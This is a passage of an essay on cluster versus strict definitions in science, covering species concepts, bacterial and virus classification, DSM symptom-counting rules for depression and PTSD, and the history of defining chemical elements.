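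Brigandt also argues that species can be both individuals and kinds. "This animal is a part of the tiger species" and "this animal is a member of the kind tiger" can express the same fact, and a biologist can restate the claim that a species changed as the claim that its members had different properties at different times. He recommends speaking of species as individuals when asking how they arise, change and die out, and as kinds when classifying organisms by the characters they share. Those who call species individuals still have to say what makes an animal part of one species and not another. The features they name, such as descent and interbreeding, are the ones Boyd's followers put in the cluster.

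If that is right, the choice between individuals and kinds doesn't settle how to define "tiger", but it does affect what needs explaining. Tigers resemble one another closely enough that a vet can learn a great deal about one from the anatomy of another, and Boyd's theory started from that resemblance. A surgeon, by contrast, can learn almost nothing about a brain from a liver. Someone who thinks of tigers as parts of a species therefore has to explain why these parts, unlike most, resemble one another.

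### Relations in the cluster

Wilson and colleagues divide the properties of a species into surface properties and basic ones. Stripes and long canine teeth are surface properties, useful for recognising tigers. They occur together because of basic properties, most of which are relations: tigers descend from the same founding population, can breed with one another, and live in similar ways. The relation that does most to hold a species together can vary between species and has to be identified empirically.

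Wilson and colleagues test the account on a cluster of ten properties, labelled *a* to *j*. One organism has *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*. Both could be members, although they share none of the ten properties. A third organism has *g*, *h*, *i* and *j*, so it shares a property with each of the others, but it might still not be a member. Counting properties can't separate it from the other two, because each organism has four. Wilson and colleagues say that biologists have to find out why the properties occur together, and how many others are lost when one is absent. A tiger that can't breed because of an injury has lost little else. If a whole population can't breed with other tigers, it no longer receives their genes, and its other traits can drift away from theirs.

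### Soldiers, larvae and parasitic males

The most serious problem for the cluster view is more systematic variation. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but do not interbreed. In the deep-sea anglerfish *Linophryne arborifera*, the female has glowing filaments on her head, while the male is tiny, can't feed himself and survives by attaching to a female. Specialists can rarely tell which species a free-swimming male anglerfish belongs to. Classifying by similarity would put the two kinds of fly in one species and the male and female anglerfish in different ones.

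Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005) argue in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* that such cases are normal. A beetle is a larva, then a pupa, then an adult. Soldiers in some ant species are nearly 200 times the size of the workers and have different heads. These differences are stable, and natural selection often maintains them, so they can't be lapses in a process that would otherwise make all members alike.

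In 1999, Boyd tried to allow for such differences with conditional properties, such as having certain plumage if male. Ereshefsky and Matthen warn that any difference can be turned into a shared property this way. Bees and apes, for example, would share the property of having antennae if they have one set of genes and hair if they have another. A defender can require that a single causal process produce the whole conditional pattern, but Ereshefsky and Matthen say that no such process exists for male and female mammals, whose chromosomes and development differ.

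They overstate the difference. Early mammalian embryos of both sexes have the same unspecialised gonads, which develop into testes or ovaries depending mainly on a gene called *Sry*, normally on the Y chromosome. In 1991 Peter Koopman and colleagues reported that some mouse embryos with two X chromosomes developed as males after receiving this gene. A female mouse embryo therefore carries nearly everything needed to make a male body. This fits well with Brigandt's account, in which all members share a set of features that helps to produce both forms, with one factor added in males and another in females.

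Magnus (2011), in *Drakes, seadevils, and similarity fetishism*, raises a different objection to conditional properties. He finds them clear enough in the bluehead wrasse, a reef fish whose females can turn into males. But he argues that if they are allowed in general, a duck that loses a leg to a fox still has the property of being two-legged unless something removes a leg. Every duck has that property, so the theory implicitly includes a necessary condition, which it was meant to avoid.

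Magnus drops the requirement that all members of a species share one list of properties. Female and male ducks have different but overlapping clusters of properties, and a single process of reproduction and selection produces both sexes, since it takes a female and a male to have offspring of either sex. On this view, a species extends as far as that process does. It is a complex of related clusters, which in anglerfish hardly overlap.

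This solution allows a kind to consist of clusters with almost nothing in common, so studying one member may reveal little about another. Yet reliable inference was the reason for wanting natural kinds. Magnus accepts this limitation and says that kinds also serve explanation. He regards anglerfish as too unusual to guide taxonomy in general. But inference is more reliable than he suggests. A biologist who has examined a few female and a few male anglerfish of one species can predict what the next female or male will look like, and that a population of females will have males nearby.

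Ereshefsky and Matthen also want an explanation of the differences among members of a species. Large antlers are typical of male elk, probably in part because they affect which males get to mate with females. A biologist who studied "male elk" as a kind on its own would miss that cause. The biologist E. O. Wilson explained the proportions of ant castes by what a whole colony needs to cope with different dangers. Brigandt replies that an account of what makes something a member of a species needn't also explain how its members come to differ. That seems fair, provided the account doesn't treat the differences as mistakes.

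### Is ancestry a strict condition?

If a causal process decides membership in a species, common descent seems to be required of every member. Boyd disagreed. He was willing to treat lineages that arose through separate hybridisations as one species when they tended to evolve in similar ways. Ereshefsky and Matthen object that taxonomists reject groups with separate origins as artificial, such as a group of birds and mammals based on warm-bloodedness, which the two evolved independently. They say Boyd's view can let similarity override descent, contrary to modern taxonomy.

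Another reason they put descent first is that the mechanisms that hold a species together can vary among its members as much as colour or size does. In their example, one organism has barriers 1, 2 and 3 against breeding with outsiders, another has 2, 3 and 4, and a third has 3, 4 and 5. The first can breed with the second and the second with the third, but the first can't breed with the third. Ring species have a similar structure. Their populations form a chain around an obstacle such as a mountain range, and neighbouring populations interbreed but distant ones can't. To explain why these different mechanisms all belong to one species, we have to mention the lineage that connects them.

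Defenders of the cluster view reply that ancestry can be in the cluster, but they don't all give it the same status. Wilson and colleagues, including Brigandt, call it a typical feature of most species. In his own paper, Brigandt says that any species in a larger group, such as a family or order, *must* descend from the group's founding species.

Most taxonomists now think a group larger than a species, such as the mammals, should consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Descent from that ancestor is then necessary and sufficient for membership, so the definition doesn't depend on a cluster of properties. Traits such as fur and milk are only evidence that an animal is a mammal.

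At the level of species, descent can't be enough to make an organism a member. If an isolated population of tigers became a new species, its members would still descend from the first tigers. Only the other causes in the cluster, such as interbreeding and a shared way of life, could determine where on the family tree the tigers stop.

Descent from one founding population may not always be necessary either. The goatsbeard *Tragopogon miscellus* arose when two other goatsbeard species crossed. According to a biology textbook quoted in *Specieslike clusters based on identical ancestor points* (Alexander, 2026), the species grows mainly by its own reproduction, but further crosses between the parent species continue to add new members. Botanists count these newcomers as *Tragopogon miscellus*, although they don't descend from the earlier ones. So hybrid species of the kind Boyd describes do exist,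 and the rule that Ereshefsky and Matthen take from taxonomy has exceptions. But these plants all have the same two parent species, and nobody would count a lookalike from an unrelated family as a member.

A good definition of "tiger" therefore seems to combine a nearly strict condition, descent from earlier tigers or membership of the founding population, with a cluster of causes that determines how far the species extends. A stripeless cub meets both parts of this definition, but Kripke's reptile fails the first, however closely it otherwise resembles a tiger.

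### Species from family trees alone

Alexander's paper tests how much a definition can get out of ancestry if it uses no traits at all. His only data are the dates on which organisms were born and who their parents were. He also assumes, as a simplification, that life never dies out, so that the family tree goes on forever. A set of organisms is a "specieslike cluster" if it meets three conditions:

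1. Links between parents and children connect all its members.
2. For every member, either only finitely many organisms in the set descend from it, or only finitely many do not.
3. An organism that has both an ancestor and a descendant in the set belongs to the set too.

The second condition comes from a result about populations in which everyone has two parents. The mathematician Joseph Chang showed that, in a simple model with a constant population of *n*, anyone who lived more than about 1.77 log₂ *n* generations ago is probably an ancestor of everybody alive today or of nobody. For a population of a million, this is about 35 generations. Alexander argues that the same should happen in any real species, given enough time. Humans could try to prevent it by sending colonists into space and never contacting them again, but after millions of years the colonists and the people on Earth would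 be different species.

Under these conditions, if two infinite specieslike clusters share infinitely many organisms whose lines never die out, they differ over only finitely many such organisms. Two taxonomists who respected the conditions could therefore disagree about some early members, but they couldn't draw boundaries that cut across each other forever.

The conditions also have the odd consequence that a single organism is a specieslike cluster. It is trivially connected to itself, a set with one member can't contain infinitely many of anything, and no organism can be born both before and after it. The problem extends beyond Alexander's example, because every finite set meets the second condition. If all the organisms that have lived up to this morning, from bacteria to elephants, have a common origin, they would form one specieslike cluster.

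If we repaired this by accepting only clusters that can't be made any larger, some organisms wouldn't belong to any cluster. Suppose a lineage splits into two branches that both last forever. A cluster can contain the ancestor, the whole of one branch and the first ten organisms of the other, or the first eleven, or the first twelve, and so on. But it can't contain both branches in full without breaking the second condition, so there is no largest cluster.

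Alexander proves that every organism belongs to a largest set if two more conditions are added. All the other members must descend from one member, and any member with infinitely many descendants must have infinitely many of them in the set. On this version, the human species could include all our nonhuman ancestors, and Alexander suggests that the sets might be better called chains of species. Specieslike clusters have strict definitions despite their name, and Alexander's work supports the view that descent alone doesn't determine where a species begins.

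### The gap between bacterial genomes

Microbiologists have tried the opposite approach and sorted bacteria by likeness alone. They have largely replaced an older test of how well two strains' DNA pairs up with average nucleotide identity, which is computed from sequences. Software cuts one genome into pieces, looks for the matching stretch of the other genome, and averages the percentage of identical DNA letters. Microbiologists usually put two strains in the same species if this average is about 95% or higher, which corresponds roughly to the old 70% threshold for pairing.

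In 2018 Chirag Jain and colleagues used the measure to compare about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, or about eight billion pairs. In 99.8% of the pairs the identity was either above 95% or below 83%. This gap appears to support Yudkowsky's picture of dense regions with emptier space between them, but the 99.8% figure exaggerates the support, because most pairs of bacteria drawn from a large collection are only distantly related and would be expected to have low identity.

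Connor Murray, Yingnan Gao and Martin Wu argued in 2021 that biased sampling had produced the gap. Laboratories have sequenced some species, especially those that cause disease, thousands of times. A thousand genomes from one species make 499,500 pairs, nearly all of them highly similar, but there would be no such pairs if each genome came from a different species. A few heavily sequenced species can therefore create a peak above 95% similarity, and if nobody has sequenced their nearest relatives, the range below the peak will look empty.

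Matthew Olm and colleagues had tried to avoid this bias in a 2020 study. They compared 5,203 genomes assembled from DNA in 1,457 environmental samples, instead of relying on strains that laboratories had chosen to grow. The gap near 95% appeared in bacteria from the human gut, soil and the ocean. They also estimated how often bacteria exchange matching stretches of DNA, and found that the exchange fell towards zero at about the same point. This suggests that the gap exists because bacteria with similar genomes swap DNA, which helps to keep them similar, and stop swapping once they have drifted too far apart.

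On this evidence, the gap is probably real as a general tendency, but that doesn't make 95% the right boundary for every group of bacteria. The boundary certainly doesn't work for all life. Humans and chimpanzees differ in only about 1.2% of the letters in matching stretches of their DNA, so the bacterial rule would make them one species.

### Cell types

Cell biologists have much the same problem with types of cell, and Doyle's paper compares the two debates. The cells of a body share a genome, so a neuron differs from a liver cell in which genes are active. Researchers can now measure this one cell at a time, and in many cases they find continuous variation where they had expected separate types. Some cell biologists compare cell types to the elements of the periodic table, while others treat them as property clusters or as sets to which a cell can belong with some probability. Stem cells,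 which can renew themselves and give rise to other types of cell, are hard to define. Wilson and colleagues list eight typical properties, with exceptions to each, and report that three studies of the genes especially active in stem cells had only one gene in common. Some researchers have proposed that being a stem cell is a function, which a cell can have to a greater or lesser degree and can gain or lose as its surroundings change. On that view, a cell's internal properties would not be enough to tell whether it is a stem cell, because the answer would also depend on where in the body it is.

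## What happened when sciences adopted cluster definitions as official rules?

Two scientific bodies have made cluster definitions official. In 1991 the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV), which decides how virologists classify viruses, defined a virus species as a polythetic class, one with no distinguishing property that every member must have. The definition didn't list the relevant properties or set a threshold for how many a virus needed, and the ICTV removed the word "polythetic" in 2013. The American Psychiatric Association has defined many mental disorders by counting symptoms since 1980. Its definitions give exact lists and thresholds but leave out causes almost entirely.

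### How viruses came to have species

Until 1991 the ICTV sorted viruses into families and genera but had no agreed concept of a species. Plant virologists were the main opponents. They thought a species had to be an interbreeding community, as in Ernst Mayr's definition, and viruses replicate without mating. They also feared that adopting species would bring Latin names. Van Regenmortel (2016) recounts in *Classes, taxa and categories in hierarchical virus classification* that earlier definitions had not helped. The ICTV's 1982 report, for example, described a species as a cluster of strains that shared a set of stable properties, but nobody had defined "strain".

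Marc van Regenmortel, a virologist who later became the ICTV's president, proposed the successful definition in 1989. He defined a virus species as a polythetic class of viruses that forms a replicating lineage and occupies a particular ecological niche. The lineage requirement ensured that members were related by descent and didn't merely look alike. The niche included which hosts and tissues a virus infects and what disease it causes.

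He wanted the word "polythetic" because of a problem that arises only at the lowest level of a classification, the species. Properties that hardly ever change, such as the structure of the particle or the way the genome is copied, are useful for defining a family of viruses. All herpesviruses, for instance, have double-stranded DNA inside a twenty-sided shell with an envelope around it. But species in the same genus share these properties, so they can't be used to tell the species apart. The properties that do differ between closely related species, such as host range, severity of disease and reactions with antibodies, can change after a few mutations, so they also vary within a species. If a definition required a particular one of these properties, a virus that lost it by mutation would no longer belong to its species.

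The concept helped tidy up the official lists. According to *Emerging Issues in Virus Taxonomy*, the ICTV had listed more than 3,600 viral entities in the mid-1990s, often without distinguishing species from strains. Its 2000 report recognised 1,550 species and gave criteria for separating them in many genera. Specialist study groups chose the criteria, which differed between families, partly because people want finer distinctions among viruses that infect humans than among those that infect insects.

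Study groups couldn't tell from the definition alone where one species ended and the next began, and Van Regenmortel never claimed they could. He and his co-author Brian Mahy pointed out that a definition of "car" doesn't help anyone tell a Ford from a Toyota. But many virologists had expected practical guidance, and their disappointment contributed to the later dispute.

### The change of 2013

In 2012 four members of the ICTV's executive committee, Andrew King, Mike Adams, Elliot Lefkowitz and Eric Carstens, proposed a replacement definition. A species would be a monophyletic group (the descendants of a common ancestor) whose properties are distinguished from those of other species by "multiple criteria". *Comments to proposed modification to code rule 3.21 (defining virus species)* (2012) records the argument that followed on the ICTV's website.

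King and his colleagues argued that the 1991 definition contradicted itself. If every member of a species belongs to the same lineage and occupies the same niche, the members have properties in common, so the species isn't polythetic. Van Regenmortel replied that these shared properties weren't the ones that distinguish a species from its neighbours. His reply seems right. The definition required shared descent and used a cluster of properties to mark off one part of the family tree, much as a good definition of "tiger" does. The word "polythetic" applied only to the cluster.

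The proposers had a better case against including the niche in the definition. Cucumber mosaic virus infects plants from more than 85 families, so its particular niche is hard to identify. Relying on hosts had also split very similar viruses into separate species called *Goose coronavirus*, *Pheasant coronavirus*, *Pigeon coronavirus* and *Turkey coronavirus*.

Monophyly, by contrast, could settle some disputes. Virologists had found evidence that the polioviruses are one branch within a larger lineage, *Enterovirus C*. If *Poliovirus* stayed a separate species, *Enterovirus C* would lack some of its ancestor's descendants. If *Poliovirus* became a species inside *Enterovirus C*, one species would contain another, and the two would no longer have the same rank. The committee therefore abolished *Poliovirus* and moved its members into the larger species.

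Thirteen other virologists commented on the proposal, and none supported it. Van Regenmortel's main objection was that strains, genera and families can all be monophyletic too, so the new wording fit any group in the classification. The proposers added that a species is the lowest level in the hierarchy, but this doesn't specify how narrow a species should be. Frederick Murphy, a former president of the ICTV, worried that study groups could choose whatever criteria suited them. "Splitters" would make a species of every isolate, and "lumpers" would merge important pathogens into larger species. Van Regenmortel offered to replace "polythetic class" with "cluster class", which he thought easier to understand, and keep the rest of the existing definition.

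His chief example of what could go wrong was the begomoviruses, which whiteflies spread among crops such as tomato and cotton. Specialists had put two begomoviruses in different species if less than 89% of the letters matched in one part of their genomes. In 2012 he reported that this rule had produced 178 species, and in 2016 he reported 288. Many of them infect the same crop and cause nearly the same disease, so virologists had to name them after places, as with *Tomato leaf curl New Delhi virus* and *Tomato leaf curl Comoros virus*. In a related genus, a threshold of 75% gave only about a dozen species. In another, lowering the threshold from 89% to 77% removed more than half of the species.

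King and his colleagues answered that such thresholds were not arbitrary, because specialists put them at gaps in the data, where few pairs of genomes fall. This is a good answer for some families but a weak one for the begomoviruses, since according to Van Regenmortel a 2015 revision found no major peaks or valleys in the distribution. The specialists set a new threshold of 91% anyway and ended up with 307 species.

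But the begomoviruses are also poor evidence for keeping the old definition. The specialists adopted the 89% threshold while that definition was in force, even though the word "polythetic" was supposed to rule out species based on a single criterion.

*Virus species polemics*, a paper by 14 senior virologists, six of them life members of the ICTV, urged the membership to keep the 1991 definition. About 41% of the 165 members voted. The change to the definition passed by 45 votes to 21, with two abstentions, whereas most of the other amendments on the same ballot passed unanimously.

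### Viruses known only from their genomes

The dispute soon began to matter in practice. Researchers can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of seawater, soil or sewage and use software to assemble complete viral genomes from the fragments. Often nobody has seen the virus, grown it in a laboratory or identified its host. Simmonds and Aiewsakun (2018), in *Virus classification*, noted that without this traditional evidence, virologists would have to classify such viruses largely or entirely by how similar their genomes are.

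An expert group that the ICTV convened in 2016 supported admitting these viruses, and the ICTV adopted the policy in 2017. Smith, Simmonds and Siddell (2026), in *Virus taxonomy and the ICTV*, credit this policy with the rise in the number of official species from 4,853 in 2018 to 17,554. Few of the added species could have met a definition that required an ecological niche, unless virologists guessed the niche from the sequence.

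Van Regenmortel (2017), in *Comment on "50 years of the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses"*, called the policy utterly unrealistic. He argued that sorting genomes isn't sorting viruses, just as sorting engines isn't sorting cars, and that nobody can reliably tell from a sequence which hosts a virus infects or how ill it makes them. The Australian plant virologist Adrian Gibbs replied on the same page that van Regenmortel had wrongly treated the genome as one property. The genome of tobacco mosaic virus has 6,395 letters, each one of four possibilities, so it provides many separate characters. Gibbs added that nobody had ever used the 1991 definition to define a virus species. Virologists had always inferred that the members had a common ancestor, then looked for stretches of sequence that they all inherited from it.

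Gibbs was right that a genome contains thousands of characters, but a percentage reduces them to a single number. Neither man remarked that "at least 91% of the letters match" is a counting rule like "at least three of five". A virus can mismatch at any position and still qualify, as long as it matches at enough others. The ICTV removed the word "polythetic" while its specialists increasingly relied on a rule that is polythetic in form. Van Regenmortel's real objection was to the properties they counted, because he cared more about hosts and diseases than about the letters of a genome.

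Van Regenmortel also argued against defining a species by one inherited stretch of sequence. Gibbs and others had found a combination of 47 letters that every sequenced tobacco mosaic virus had and its relatives lacked. Van Regenmortel objected that you can't know that all members have the motif until you know which viruses are members. Virologists could avoid this problem by starting from agreed specimens, as in Putnam's account of "water".

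### The wording in force

The rule now appears in ICTV's *The International Code of Virus Classification and Nomenclature* (2025). It distinguishes a species taxon, a category at the lowest level of the hierarchy, from a biological species, which is still "a monophyletic group of viruses" that differs from others by multiple criteria. The study groups choose the criteria, which can include hosts, affected tissues, disease severity, antibody reactions and genome similarity. Establishing a new species requires publishing a genome that includes all the protein-coding genes of a representative virus.

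Smith and colleagues interpret the rule loosely. They write that members match "one or more" defining criteria, though they say it is better to use as many as possible. In practice, where virologists draw the line between species still depends on what they care about. West Nile virus and Usutu virus belong to different species because they differ in where they occur and how dangerous they are, even though their genomes are more alike than those of the four types of dengue virus, which all belong to one species. The paper *What do we want from a species-level classification?* objects to mixing criteria in this way and argues that species limits should depend only on whether lineages evolve independently.

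The poliovirus decision also had a drawback. Polioviruses now share a species with coxsackievirus A1, which doesn't attack the nervous system as they do, so doctors can no longer tell from the species name whether to fear paralysis. Smith and colleagues say that the ICTV will have to consider how to handle such differences within a species.

One solution is to use more than one classification. In *Four principles to establish a universal virus taxonomy*, Simmonds, Adriaenssens and colleagues (2023) recommend that the official taxonomy follow descent at every level, but that doctors and regulators keep categories such as "arboviruses" (viruses that insects and ticks carry). Arboviruses don't form a single lineage, but the category is useful for planning mosquito control.

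### Why psychiatrists began to count symptoms

The second edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published in 1968, described depressive neurosis in a few lines as an excessive reaction to an inner conflict or to an event such as a bereavement. Psychiatrists had to judge whether a reaction was excessive and whether there was an inner conflict, and such judgments varied greatly. In the 1960s, hospitals in New York diagnosed schizophrenia much more often than hospitals in London. When a joint British and American project interviewed patients in both cities by the same method, most of the difference disappeared, so it had come mainly from how psychiatrists diagnosed patients.

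The third edition, DSM-III (1980), replaced these descriptions with explicit lists of criteria. Its editors, led by Robert Spitzer, mostly left out causes because psychiatrists of different schools disagreed about them. Psychiatrists of any school could check whether a patient had slept badly for two weeks.

In the current version, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks:

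1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a marked change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation or slowness that other people can notice
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble concentrating or making decisions
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The definition also requires, among other things, that the symptoms cause significant distress or impair the person's life, and that they not be due to a drug or another medical condition.

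Spitzer later told the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat that the threshold of five, which was not derived from data, was a matter of consensus, because four had seemed too few and six too many.

### The arithmetic

The number of different symptom sets that qualify is the number of sets with five or more symptoms, minus the number of those drawn only from the seven symptoms other than depressed mood and loss of interest.

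| Symptoms present | Ways to choose them from nine | Ways with neither core symptom | Ways that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 256 | 29 | 227 |

Two patients who each have five of the nine symptoms must share at least one, but they needn't share more. Suppose Anna has depressed mood, poor appetite, insomnia, fatigue and guilt. Ben has lost interest in everything, is visibly slowed down, can't concentrate, thinks about suicide and sleeps twelve hours a day. They share only the sleep item, and their sleep problems are opposite. If we count the opposite forms of appetite, sleep and movement as different symptoms, and let each patient have only one form of each, the number of qualifying combinations rises from 227 to 945.

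In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse examined which of these combinations occur in practice, using data on 3,703 depressed outpatients from a large American treatment study. They counted some opposite symptoms separately, as in the calculation above, and found 1,030 different symptom profiles. Of these, 501 belonged to only one patient each. The most common profile occurred in 1.8% of the patients.

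A long list of symptoms produces many profiles even when there is a single cause, so this variety doesn't show that depression is many different diseases. Suppose that one disease caused twelve symptoms, each in 70% of its patients and independently of the others. The most common profile would be all twelve symptoms, and only 1.4% of patients would have it (0.7¹² ≈ 0.014).

A more serious problem is that the rule, beyond requiring a core symptom, counts all symptoms equally. In an earlier paper on the same group of patients, Fried and Nesse found that sad mood accounted for about 21% of the variation in how impaired patients were in daily life, while sleeping too much accounted for less than 1%. Two patients with six symptoms each may therefore be impaired to very different degrees.

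Post-traumatic stress disorder has far more possible symptom combinations. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Richard Bryant gave the count in the title of their 2013 paper, *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The manual's fifth edition lists twenty symptoms in four groups and requires a minimum number from each group.

| Group | Symptoms listed | Minimum | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
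| Reliving the event | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| Avoidance | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative thoughts and moods | 7 | 2 | 120 |
| Being on edge | 6 | 2 | 57 |

The third group has seven symptoms, which allow 2⁷ = 128 sets, or 120 without the empty set and the seven single-symptom sets. Multiplying 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 gives 636,120, so the published count is right. The previous edition, with seventeen symptoms in three groups, allowed 79,794 combinations. Two patients can now have the disorder without sharing any of the twenty symptoms, but both must have been exposed to a traumatic event, such as a serious injury or a threat of death.

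In field trials for the fifth edition, clinicians agreed more about post-traumatic stress disorder than about major depression, even though more combinations of symptoms qualify for post-traumatic stress disorder. This suggests that a large number of combinations does not by itself make a diagnosis unreliable. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when clinicians agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression. One possible reason for the difference is that clinicians can more easily establish that a traumatic event occurred than that a common complaint such as fatigue is severe enough to count.

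A kappa of 0.28 is low for a system meant to produce agreement. Some earlier trials reported much higher kappas for depression, but they often used trained interviewers or chose their patients more carefully, so the comparison is not fair.

The list still seems to pick out a distinct condition better than a looser definition would. In 2020 Na Cai and colleagues compared several ways of identifying depression in the UK Biobank, a health database of half a million people. Common genetic variants explained more of the variation in depression when the researchers applied criteria close to the manual's than when they counted people who said they had sought help for low mood or nerves. The genetic signals from the looser definitions were also less specific to depression.

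### Mechanistic property clusters

The people who wrote the manual expected research to eventually find the causes they had left out, and for major depression it has found many. An international genetic study published in 2025 compared more than 680,000 people with depression to several million without it and identified 697 associated variants, each with a tiny effect. Poverty, childhood abuse, bereavement and physical illness also raise the risk.

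In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), Kenneth Kendler, Peter Zachar and Carl Craver responded to this sort of evidence by adapting Boyd's theory and proposing that disorders are mechanistic property clusters. On this view, causes at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to beliefs, relationships and culture, reinforce one another and produce a fairly stable pattern of symptoms. No single cause is necessary, and patients can reach the same pattern by different routes. Kendler, Zachar and Craver rejected the idea that each disorder has an essence, since attempts to find one cause for each had failed, but they didn't want to conclude that psychiatrists' categories are only social constructions or convenient labels.

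The proposal explains how a disorder could be real and still have blurred edges and varied members. It is less helpful to a committee deciding whether depression is one disorder or five. Craver himself had argued that human interests partly determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins. The proposal also leaves open whether any particular diagnosis in the manual names such a cluster. Chloé de Canson's defence of mechanisms concerned diseases like multiple sclerosis, where researchers can describe much of the process that produces the symptoms, but nobody can yet do this for depression.

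### Symptoms that cause one another

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a different answer, that the missing common cause doesn't exist. A person can have a brain tumour without a headache, because the tumour is distinct from the headache it may cause. Borsboom and Angélique Cramer argued in 2013 that depression isn't distinct from its symptoms in this way, but is a network of symptoms that cause one another. For example, insomnia makes people tired, tired people can't concentrate, poor concentration leads to trouble at work, and worry about work keeps them awake.

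A small invented model shows how this could explain an illness that outlasts its trigger. Suppose there are four symptoms, insomnia, fatigue, poor concentration and low mood, and each appears and persists whenever at least two of the others are present. If a noisy neighbour causes only insomnia, the person recovers when the noise stops. But if losing a job causes low mood at the same time, fatigue and poor concentration follow, and all four symptoms persist even after the neighbour moves out and the person finds a new job. Treating insomnia alone doesn't help for long, since the other three symptoms bring it back. Suppressing two symptoms together leaves too few to sustain the other two, so those disappear as well.

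The network view fits Boyd's theory well, because he allowed for properties that help cause one another. The evidence for the network view is mixed. In 2015 Claudia van Borkulo and colleagues studied 515 patients with depression and found that symptoms were more closely connected among those who were still ill two years later than among those who had recovered. A later study of depressed adolescents by Lizanne Schweren and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference of this kind between those who responded well to treatment and those who didn't.

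Such studies also rely on correlations between symptoms, and statisticians have shown that a network and a hidden common cause can predict exactly the same correlations. Experiments are more informative. Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported a trial in 2017 with 3,755 British university students who had insomnia. Those assigned to online sleep therapy slept better and had slightly less paranoia and fewer hallucinations than those who received only usual care. The therapy may have affected more than sleep, but the result is what one would expect if some symptoms cause others.

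If the network view is right, counting symptoms is a crude measure, because five symptoms might keep a person ill for years if they are closely connected but soon fade if they are only loosely connected.

### Plans for the manual's next edition

Other researchers have proposed replacing categories with scales. In 2010 the US National Institute of Mental Health began a research programme that studies functions such as fear and reward across the usual diagnoses. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, which a group of psychologists and psychiatrists introduced in 2017, places each patient on several dimensions, such as a tendency to distress. Scales avoid the sharp difference between four symptoms and five, although doctors and insurers still need a cut-off to decide whom to treat.

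In January 2026 a committee of the American Psychiatric Association published its ideas for the next edition of the DSM in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. It suggested changing the name to *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and giving more room to biological measurements, patients' social and cultural circumstances, and how well they function in daily life. The additions would supply some of the information about causes and consequences that DSM-III left out. They wouldn't yet replace the lists of symptoms, because few biological measurements are accurate enough to diagnose an individual patient.

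### The form of the rule or the missing cause?

In virology, the cluster definition led reluctant specialists to accept species at all, and it gave them a reason not to expel a virus from a species over a single mutation. It caused few problems but, as the begomoviruses showed, also placed few constraints on classification. In psychiatry, the counting rules gave doctors and researchers in different countries a common vocabulary, which clinical trials need. But the rules also group together patients who differ widely, so averaging a trial's results across them can hide the benefit of a drug that helps only some.

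A strict definition wouldn't have prevented that. Fever is strictly defined as a body temperature above some threshold, yet its causes range from malaria to heatstroke to a drug reaction. Requiring all nine symptoms for a diagnosis of depression would make the patients look more alike and leave most of the present ones without a diagnosis, but it wouldn't ensure that the remaining patients were ill for the same reason.

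A counting rule can identify the same disease in patients with different signs when the cause is known, as it is for rheumatic fever. Since 1944 doctors have diagnosed rheumatic fever with the Jones criteria, which in their usual form require evidence of a recent streptococcal infection and either two major signs or one major and two minor ones. One patient may have an inflamed heart and painful joints, and another may have jerky, involuntary movements and lumps under the skin. Although these patients share no major signs, doctors have good reason to say that they have the same disease, and long-term penicillin helps protect both from another attack.

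The main problem in psychiatry therefore seems to be the lack of a known mechanism. Counting symptoms adds to the problem only when people forget that the cutoff of five was a compromise and treat a patient with four symptoms as healthy, or assume that two patients with the same diagnosis need the same treatment.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't solve every problem, however. Virologists know that viruses of one species resemble one another because they inherited their genomes from a common ancestor. But mutations accumulate gradually, so virologists still had to choose between cutoffs of 89% and 91% for the begomoviruses.

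## When does a strict definition serve a science better?

A strict definition leaves fewer borderline cases when there are clear gaps between the things being classified. Elements differ by whole numbers of protons, so defining an element by its proton number leaves almost no borderline cases. Chemists took more than a century to find those gaps because they began by sorting atoms by weight. Virologists had no such gap in their data to guide them when they raised the sequence identity threshold for begomovirus species from 89% to 91%.

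### From atomic weight to atomic number

In 1789 Lavoisier defined an element as a substance that chemists had not managed to break down into simpler ones. That gave chemists a working test, but it did not explain what makes two samples of iron alike. John Dalton proposed in 1808 that all atoms of one element have the same weight, and that atoms of different elements have different weights. Chemists could work out relative weights by analysing compounds, so they came to treat atomic weight as the mark of an element. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by weight in his periodic table and found that similar chemical behaviour recurred at intervals.

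A few elements were out of order by atomic weight. Iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine, but to stand in their column it has to come after tellurium, which is heavier. Mendeleev put iodine there anyway and supposed that somebody had weighed tellurium wrongly, but tellurium is heavier by modern measurements too (127.6, against 126.9 for iodine).

Radioactivity caused more serious trouble. By 1913 researchers had described more than thirty radioactive substances, which they told apart by how fast they decayed, but the periodic table had only about a dozen places for them. They could not separate some of these substances chemically. The British chemist Frederick Soddy concluded that atoms of different weights can occupy the same place in the table, and called such atoms isotopes, from the Greek for "same place". Lead from uranium ores had an atomic weight of about 206 and lead from thorium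 ores nearly 208, compared with 207.2 for ordinary lead, yet all three reacted the same way.

Physicists then found that many ordinary elements are mixtures of isotopes. No chlorine atom has the element's measured weight of 35.45, because about three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh 35 units and the rest weigh 37. Dalton's rule also failed because atoms of different elements can have the same weight, as some atoms of argon, potassium and calcium all weigh 40 units.

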